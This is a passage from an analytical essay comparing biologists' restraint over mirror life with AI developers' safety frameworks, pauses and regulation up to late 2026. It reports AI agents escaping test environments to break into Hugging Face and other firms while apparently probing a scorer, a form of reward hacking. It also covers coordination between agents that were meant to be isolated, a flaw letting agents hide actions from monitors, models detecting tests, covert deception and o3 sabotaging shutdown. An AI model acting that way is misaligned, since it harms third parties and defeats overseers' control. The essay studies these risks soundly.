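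That promise goes further than anything the American government accepted over the hydrogen bomb, which it developed because the Soviet Union could probably build one too. The promise makes more sense for mirror bacteria, which would be poor weapons because they could infect the attacker's own people and crops. An enemy's possession of them would therefore give a country no reason to want its own. Kalra and colleagues still worry that some government might think it could control them.

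Around the time of these papers, researchers came closer to the checkpoint that Zhu had proposed. A team at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, assembled a synthetic cell from non-living components and nicknamed it SpudCell. It could copy its DNA, grow and divide for a few generations. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, it is not alive in the usual sense, so it does not quite meet Zhu's condition. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) reports that George Church, another signatory of the warning, pointed to a second advance from his own laboratory. His team had altered how ordinary cells build proteins so that the proteins could include non-standard components. That may help with the other possible route to mirror life, which is to convert a natural cell gradually.

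Neither project aimed at mirror life, and the warning had said that most synthetic-cell research should continue. But scientists who oppose mirror life are working in fields that could make it easier to create.

On 28 and 29 September the National University of Singapore co-hosted the next major conference. Its organisers wrote in The Straits Times that scientists had not agreed on how early in the research to draw a red line. They suggested increasing scrutiny in stages as research gets closer to a replicating organism. They also cited an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who argued that a sufficiently powerful AI could considerably shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium. RAND's introduction for officials, Glickstein (2026), *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published on 17 November, still gave the older estimate of ten to 30 years.

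### Why restraint was easier in some cases

| | Gene drives | Edited embryos | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from warning to feasibility | Months | Less than three years | Probably 10–30 years |
| Profit | Little, since governments and charities pay for most work | Potentially large, from fertility patients | Little from the organism, more from mirror molecules |
| Who could do it | Laboratories skilled in insect genetics | A small team with access to a fertility clinic | Nobody yet |
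| Agreement about harm | Strong on how drives spread, weaker on ecological effects | Strong on medical risks, weaker on whether editing could ever be right | Strong against making the organism, weak on the size of the danger |

Restraint seems to have depended more on how many people could do the work than on whether scientists agreed it was harmful. Most scientists thought in 2018 that editing babies was unsafe, but He Jiankui needed only a few colleagues and some willing parents. Creating mirror life would be far more expensive. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that people put the cost at something like $500 million to $1 billion. A handful of funders can therefore block it by refusing to pay, at least until it gets cheaper.

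Mirror bacteria also offer little profit. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, told Harvard Magazine in *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that chemists can now make mirror molecules without mirror cells, and that the other motive for building the cells is "just that it's a challenge". That motive still matters, since He Jiankui also wanted to do something first, but one ambitious scientist cannot easily hide a project this large.

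The mirror ribosome will be a harder test of restraint than the mirror cell. It could be useful and profitable, at least one laboratory has spent a decade trying to make one, and experts disagree about how dangerous it would be. In *Mirror life research trajectories*, RAND points out that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict.

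## AI developers' own safeguards, 2015–2026

AI has already made many people very rich, which nobody expects of mirror bacteria. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most raised in any stock-market debut, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model so that it could improve its safeguards. So AI developers sometimes hold back even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. They have also weakened several earlier promises, and between July and September 2026 four of the largest developers disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

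### Early warnings

AI researchers foresaw at least some of the problems with their systems. In 2016 Amodei, then at Google, and five colleagues published a paper on how AI systems might cause accidents. They imagined a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, and so learns to switch off its camera. They called this kind of cheating "reward hacking". The warning came from people in a position to act on it, ten years before AI agents broke into a company's systems, apparently to find out how a test was scoring them.

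In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, invited AI researchers and entrepreneurs to Asilomar, where Berg's conference had met in 1975. They produced 23 principles, which thousands of people later signed. These included cooperation between developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, and strict controls on AI that improves itself. Blue and Hogan object to the invitation-only meeting for the same reasons they object to the 1975 conference. They also find many of the principles vague. The fourteenth, for example, states that AI should benefit as many people as possible but not how.

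The vagueness of the AI principles probably mattered more than who was invited. Unlike the rules for recombinant DNA, the principles didn't name any experiments to avoid, and nobody stood to lose money by ignoring them.

In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. It released larger versions in stages over the next nine months because it feared that people would use the program to mass-produce fake news. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the largest version, so OpenAI had controlled access for about six months. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much damage, so the good outcome is little evidence that the staged release worked.

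On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading developer did so. Blue and Hogan point out that biologists in the 1970s paused first and then wrote their rules, whereas the AI letter came six years after the principles. Berg's committee had also asked for a pause in experiments that its own members wanted to do, while most signatories of the AI letter were asking others to stop.

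In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks that a six-month pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He argues that the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones, and compares the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is right that a pause is useful only if people can use the time well. But developers could have spent those six months building secure places to test their models, which they turned out to lack in 2026.

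### How a safety framework works

Later in 2023 developers began to publish *safety frameworks*, policies in which they promise certain safeguards if a model has certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first that September, with levels loosely modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A company with a framework describes what a dangerous ability would look like and tests each new model for it, so it does not have to predict when dangerous AI will arrive.

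OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical in cybersecurity, either of which is enough:

- the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and work out how to exploit them, without human help;
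- the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is the first that the company has placed at this level. The process took about four weeks:

1. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded from its latest tests that it could not rule out Critical. It announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
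2. It then ran more tests. Astra got a perfect score on a set of known software flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both.
3. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold, and that its safeguards were good enough for release.
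4. The release began on 3 September. OpenAI gave the strongest cyber functions only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems.

This is a combination of a built-in limit, since OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and access control. In OpenAI's tests, which used requests designed to get round the refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, somebody who made ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

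1 − 0.915^10 = 0.59.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including programs that screen requests and extra restrictions on suspicious accounts. But the figure is a good reason not to give everyone access to the strongest functions and rely on refusals to prevent misuse.

The other danger was that Astra might attack something unprompted. OpenAI gave it extremely hard tasks with tempting targets nearby, to see whether it would attack them instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but by the rule of three, even 100 tests without an attack would be compatible with a rate as high as 3 percent, and a widely used model does far more than 100 tasks.

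The framework worked roughly as it should have in Astra's case. OpenAI had written down the threshold beforehand, published an unwelcome result within a day and restricted a product it wanted to sell. But OpenAI itself chose the threshold and the tests, and judged whether the safeguards were good enough, much as the NIH used to judge research it had chosen to fund.

A worse problem had already appeared in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. According to Fortune (2026), the models responsible were the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and OpenAI had rated neither Critical. The framework required safeguards during development only for models at that level, so the danger came earlier than OpenAI had expected. By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite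 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Promises that competition weakened

Developers can also loosen their policies. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

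Two months later, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the risk had really changed, to announce the decision publicly, and to stay more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic's 2023 policy said it would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

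A reasonable argument for such changes is that if a careful company stops while a careless one carries on, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence over the field. But if every developer reserves the right to follow the least careful one, that developer sets the standard for everybody, as Joliot-Curie did when he published on fission in 1939.

Written pledges have not reliably predicted either restraint or its absence, though. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a techtrenches.dev blog post by a fierce critic of the company, recounts that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from that same month until June. Amodei wrote afterwards that the delay had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months.

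### The break-ins of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) could hack. The agents got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, which Fortune (2026) says OpenAI did not name. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, which is close to reward hacking.

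Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. In updates on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the test environment had not given the agents direct internet access, and that the company had deactivated the model, an unreleased research prototype. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, was more alarmed by what had happened before July. He writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and learned of this only after the attack.

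Three other developers then disclosed break-ins. The figures below come mostly from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Developer | Organisations affected | How it came to light | Date of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and four others | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Three, in tests going back to April | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs | 30 July |
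| Meta | One | Meta reported a fault in a test by an outside firm | 5 August |
| Google | Three, in May | The Wall Street Journal made an inquiry | 18 September |

Anthropic and Meta both blamed misconfigured tests that let a model reach the real internet. The testers relied on a safeguard that was not in place, as did the biologists who handled live germs they thought were dead.

Anthropic's review also gives a rough rate of break-ins. If each of the three came from a single run, the rate was one in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a developer should still expect three break-ins in 141,000 runs.

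Containment was the safeguard that failed. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, it already had the safeguards it needed but had not used them where it tested hacking, just as the Air Force had not yet installed Sandia's modification when the bombs fell at Goldsboro.

Developers were better at disclosing break-ins than at detecting them. Anthropic reported its own break-ins nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI let outside investigators publish their findings, which is a fair start on what airlines do after a crash. Google's case is more troubling. Its model had broken into three companies in May, and a prompt report might have given OpenAI two months' warning, the kind of warning TWA's pilots lacked in 1974.

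Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a guess, and he runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. But he also says every developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, and Anthropic's own disclosures support that advice.

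More cases emerged in the autumn. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Transluce, a research laboratory, reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It said the attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute them to those agents.

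### The pauses

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the pause to the attack and to early signs that Astra might be at the Critical level. A large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

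OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, this time for all its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded by finding previously unknown software flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet, although OpenAI says it found no easy way for them to do this while also avoiding detection by its monitors. It repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

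OpenAI spent those 11 days better than the influenza researchers spent their year, because it tested its safeguards and found where they failed. But outsiders could do little to check the result. OpenAI described the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

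On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched its developers' intentions. That progress evidently did not carry over to the next model. Shelving the release was expensive, and it is the clearest case of an AI developer following LeCun's rule of not building, or at least not selling, what is unsafe.

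The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, and the burden of proof is on the developer. OpenAI admits that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was recommending several layers of defence and warning against relying on a sealed test environment alone.

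Some of the pressure to slow down came from the companies' own employees, who backed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier before the details of the July attack were public. The letter urged the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown. Amodei took up the phrase for his September essay and proposed three steps. First, every leading developer should give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, as bank supervisors sometimes have in banks. Next, developers in democracies should agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments should seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators.

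### Six weeks, and how to check them

The November announcement went further. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He says that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and have more time to improve its alignment. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others, though its smaller experiments continued.

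Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the field before using it for research on more capable ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

techtrenches.dev is unimpressed. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and nobody outside will see the day when training starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, where it appeared among the risks to investors. Meanwhile, new products arrived on time, including two models ten days before the listing. The blog accepts that a delay did happen, because a false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences. Its complaint about checking is a good one, but embedded evaluators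 could largely answer it if they were free to publish the dates.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, four such delays would use up almost all of a six-month lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If he is right, the United States cannot do it alone. He wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate with China.

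Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the size of the risks depends on how people build AI, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts that the risks can be made very small without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful management will be enough for much more capable ones.

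A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and said society could raise those limits as safety improved. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

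LeCun made much the same promise in 2023. The promise is more believable now because OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted real delays. But each company still decides for itself when the danger is too great, and OpenAI complains that it makes this decision without knowing what standards its rivals follow.

### Rules from outside

Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because one company that refused to cooperate could endanger the public. Under the law he proposes, developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a leading model or use it internally, and regulators could block training as well as releases. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor,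 compared with Anthropic's own 14 days. He presents Anthropic's current measures as experiments, which the company could presumably end.

The main American agreement is much weaker than that. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It was the first agreement on slowing down to include most of the leading American developers, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

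States have gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. This makes a framework harder to ignore, but the company still decides how strict it should be. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic raised in November. Illinois's law adds audits, so the developer is no longer the only one checking whether it follows its framework. Congress may still override such laws. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to demand more.

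The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and take a model off the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is more. However, the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and the July attack happened during a test, partly through a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

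No Chinese developer signed the White House accord. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but have not agreed to any limits on what their companies may build.

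## Whether the record carries over to advanced AI

AI developers have had written safety frameworks for only about three years, which is too short a record to predict much from. People who want to know whether the developers' restraint will last therefore look to other technologies, and some have tried to collect as many cases as possible instead of arguing from one they favour.

### Catalogues of restraint

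The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argued in *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, that people are too pessimistic about holding back powerful technologies. He has collected about 160 candidate cases in which somebody delayed, abandoned or never built such a technology. He grades each case on how strong the restraint was and how well it might apply to AI. The grades are his own judgement, and many of the cases still need proper research.

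Maas's cases are mixed. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. But Maas also includes English investors who avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

The main objection is that people dropped many of these technologies because they were expensive or worked badly. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but a simpler explanation is that batteries of the time stored too little energy for the cars to go far. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to untangle and that some technologies did look unworkable or too costly. He also points to a bias in the other direction, which is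 that people remember the weapons that exist and forget the ones nobody built, or assume afterwards that those could never have worked.

A bigger problem for forecasting is that the list doesn't include the total number of dangerous technologies that people seriously considered. The 160 cases might be most of them or a tiny fraction. The list is good evidence that people sometimes hold back, but it can't show how often they do.

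In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) answers the objection about cost by listing only technologies that she guessed were valuable and that people had slowed for safety or ethical reasons. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. She also lists nuclear energy, human cloning and several kinds of weapon, but adds that the weapons may not be useful. She concludes that economic pressure to build things is weaker than people think.

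Her organisation, AI Impacts, then investigated three cases in more depth. The estimates below come from its running list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups who opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition and memories of accidents |
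| Infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards |

These sums are comparable to the money in AI, but most of the benefit would have gone to the public. A drug company that got its vaccine approved two months sooner would have earned far less than a trillion dollars. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that anyone was strongly tempted. AI companies can charge their customers directly, so the temptation is easier to see.

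The geoengineering case also shows that a scientific taboo can be fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

### Forty-three comparisons with nuclear technology

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched scholarly databases and the web and found 43 works that used a nuclear case to draw lessons for AI. They covered four subjects: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and safety rules within a country.

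Hatz found that the works agree on the main differences. AI is software, which is harder to detect than uranium. It changes quickly, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled the bomb almost from the start. There is also no shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. She argues that the comparison can still be useful, because many authors use it to identify what would not work. Several, for instance, examine the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for AI and conclude that nobody could simply copy it.

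This is a sensible defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives little support for predicting AI's future from it. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so scholars who think the comparison teaches nothing were unlikely to be among the 43.

### Normal technology or something else

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, have given the most detailed argument that the usual ways of making technology safe will work for AI. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. But they argue that capable systems won't necessarily gain the power to cause a catastrophe, because people decide what to connect them to and can do so gradually. In a slide presentation with the same title, Narayanan says AI's effects will take decades to unfold. He says "We have work to do but we're on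 track" about readiness for catastrophic risks.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that this reasoning is incomplete, because a technology can spread slowly at first and still turn out to be unlike anything before it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the usual approach fails for a more basic reason, because engineers are building machines to pursue goals with no reliable way to give them the right ones. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI predict that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international ban on developing it.

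The two sides disagree about five things that might separate AI from the earlier cases.

### Whether anyone understands how the harm would happen

Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI systems rather than build them. A language model consists of billions of numbers, which a training process adjusts until the model's answers score well. No engineer chooses each number, and researchers can so far explain only parts of what the numbers do. AI developers have no equivalent of Fermi's multiplication factor to show when a model is about to become uncontrollable.

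A fair reply is that many of AI's hazards are well understood. Researchers described reward hacking in 2016, and the break-ins of 2026 exploited familiar kinds of security flaws. Engineers have also made many technologies safe before they had a full theory of them.

But a hazard that engineers understand in one AI model may change in the next. Biologists could settle many of their worries about *E. coli* K-12 because the strain stayed much the same while they studied it. AI developers replace their models every few months, and new abilities sometimes appear that nobody planned. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor respond to a critic who thinks these emergent abilities justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. They argue that governments should instead make society more resilient to attacks,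 but admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for this.

If LeCun is right that more controllable designs will replace today's chatbots, the hazard could still become a known one. Meanwhile, companies have kept building and selling the chatbots he called unsafe. He was not contradicting himself, because he thought they were too limited to threaten humanity, but they are still an awkward example for his claim that engineers won't build what they can't make safe.

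### Whether tests show how a system will behave in use

Downer's work on airliners showed that testing can't establish very low failure rates. AI adds another difficulty, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a joint study with OpenAI on how to stop models from taking covert actions, such as lying about their work or secretly breaking a rule. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to think through written principles against deception before acting, then ran them through 26 kinds of test. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

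The researchers could not rule out that some of this large improvement came from models recognising the tests. In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned that they were probably being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer, and that models took more of them when they did not suspect a test.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 10 percent of the tests it fails to recognise and never in the ones it does recognise. If it recognises none, its chance of passing 100 tests is

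0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 38,000.

If it recognises 99 percent of them, it misbehaves in only 0.1 percent of all tests, and its chance of passing is

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90.

A clean result would be overwhelming evidence of safety in the first case and almost worthless in the second.

Engineers have previously encountered machines that behave differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception into the software, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

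Measuring behaviour in ordinary use is the natural remedy for AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend monitoring systems while they run and using circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit. This should work well for failures that people can detect and reverse, but it means finding some dangers only after a system is in use.

### Whether the hazard can work against its safeguard

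Curtiss's weakened bacteria got round one of his precautions when random mutation gave them a coating of slime. A sufficiently capable AI could instead notice a safeguard and plan how to defeat it.

Russell argues that a machine could resist being switched off without having a survival instinct. If its goal is to fetch coffee, it has a reason to keep running, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same useful steps, such as staying on and acquiring resources.

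Pinker and LeCun reply that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, which humans got from evolution. They are probably right about the desire, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on AI having one. Pinker makes a better objection in *Enlightenment Now*, where he finds it absurd that an AI could be clever enough to take over the world yet cause a disaster by misunderstanding what people wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the AI might understand and still pursue something else, because training can teach it what people want without giving it the same goals.

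Russell also replies to Pinker's point that no engineer builds a machine to serve one goal regardless of the consequences. The food processor in Pinker's example has a safety guard because its designers knew it could cut fingers, but engineers can list many goals and still forget something. A system that optimises everything on the list will often push whatever they left out to an extreme if that helps even slightly.

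Russell does not think the problem is hopeless. In 2016 he and three colleagues analysed a machine that is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to the owner and a 40 percent chance of costing 10. If it acts at once, the average value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it waits, and the owner knows which case is true, the owner will allow the good action and switch the machine off before the bad one. The average value is then

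0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

So the machine does better by leaving the switch alone. That advantage disappears if the machine becomes certain of what the owner wants, and it shrinks if the owner is a poor judge. Nobody has yet shown how to reliably give a large language model this kind of uncertainty.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether existing AI models resist being shut down. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of problems and warned them that a shutdown was coming. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even though it had been instructed to allow it. Two researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems first. When they told the models clearly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later found that clear instructions did not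 stop every model it tested from resisting. These results don't show that the models have a lasting wish to survive, but a shutdown command is a poor safeguard if it works only when worded the right way.

Experts are divided on whether people could always switch off a misbehaving AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, about a tenth of those he invited. Only 35 percent agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship.

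Field also found that the least worried experts knew least about the ideas behind the worry. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. He recommends teaching the ideas better. But the survey can't show that learning about them makes people worry, since people already worried have more reason to read about them.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not want to rely on an AI's good intentions. They would apply the computer security rule of least privilege, which gives a program access only to what its task requires. They would also have simpler, more reliable systems supervise the more capable ones. These are good precautions against today's agents, and the developers who suffered break-ins in 2026 had failed to take some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that people working with AI will remain about as capable as AI alone. AI Futures Project's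 *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control is enough without alignment. The disagreement matters most if the AI becomes better at finding flaws than the people and programs guarding it.

### How many competitors there are, and how much money

Maas admits that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Some of the technologies people gave up would have taken many years to develop, with no profitable product along the way. Others belonged to a single institution that could cancel them, or were unpopular with the public.

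Mirror life has most of these features. *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, a column in the Indian business newspaper Mint, contrasts the biologists who stopped their own research with an AI industry that carried on, and raises the question of whether the stakes in AI are too high for the industry to follow their example. The contrast was fairer before 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic accepted some costly delays. But AI developers would have to give up their main business, whereas the biologists gave up a distant project that would have earned them little.

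Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies have often competed by cutting corners on safety, and that regulation has stopped them. Their examples include American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and clothing factories. They also argue that safety can help a company win. Waymo was the most careful developer of self-driving cars and became the leader. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, sold its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence.

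This supports LeCun's claim that dangerous products don't sell, but only once the danger is visible. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged another along a San Francisco street in 2023. Steamboat boilers killed thousands of passengers before Congress passed an effective safety law in 1852. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they leave military AI out of their analysis because it has its own dynamics. But in the earlier history, governments competing for military advantage were the hardest to restrain.

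The number of competitors could still grow. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agree that they should. Most of the chips used for advanced AI are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is rising quickly. Companies are also racing to automate AI research, which might make dangerous development harder to restrict. According to the paper, however, nobody knows how widely the chips would have to spread before control became impossible.

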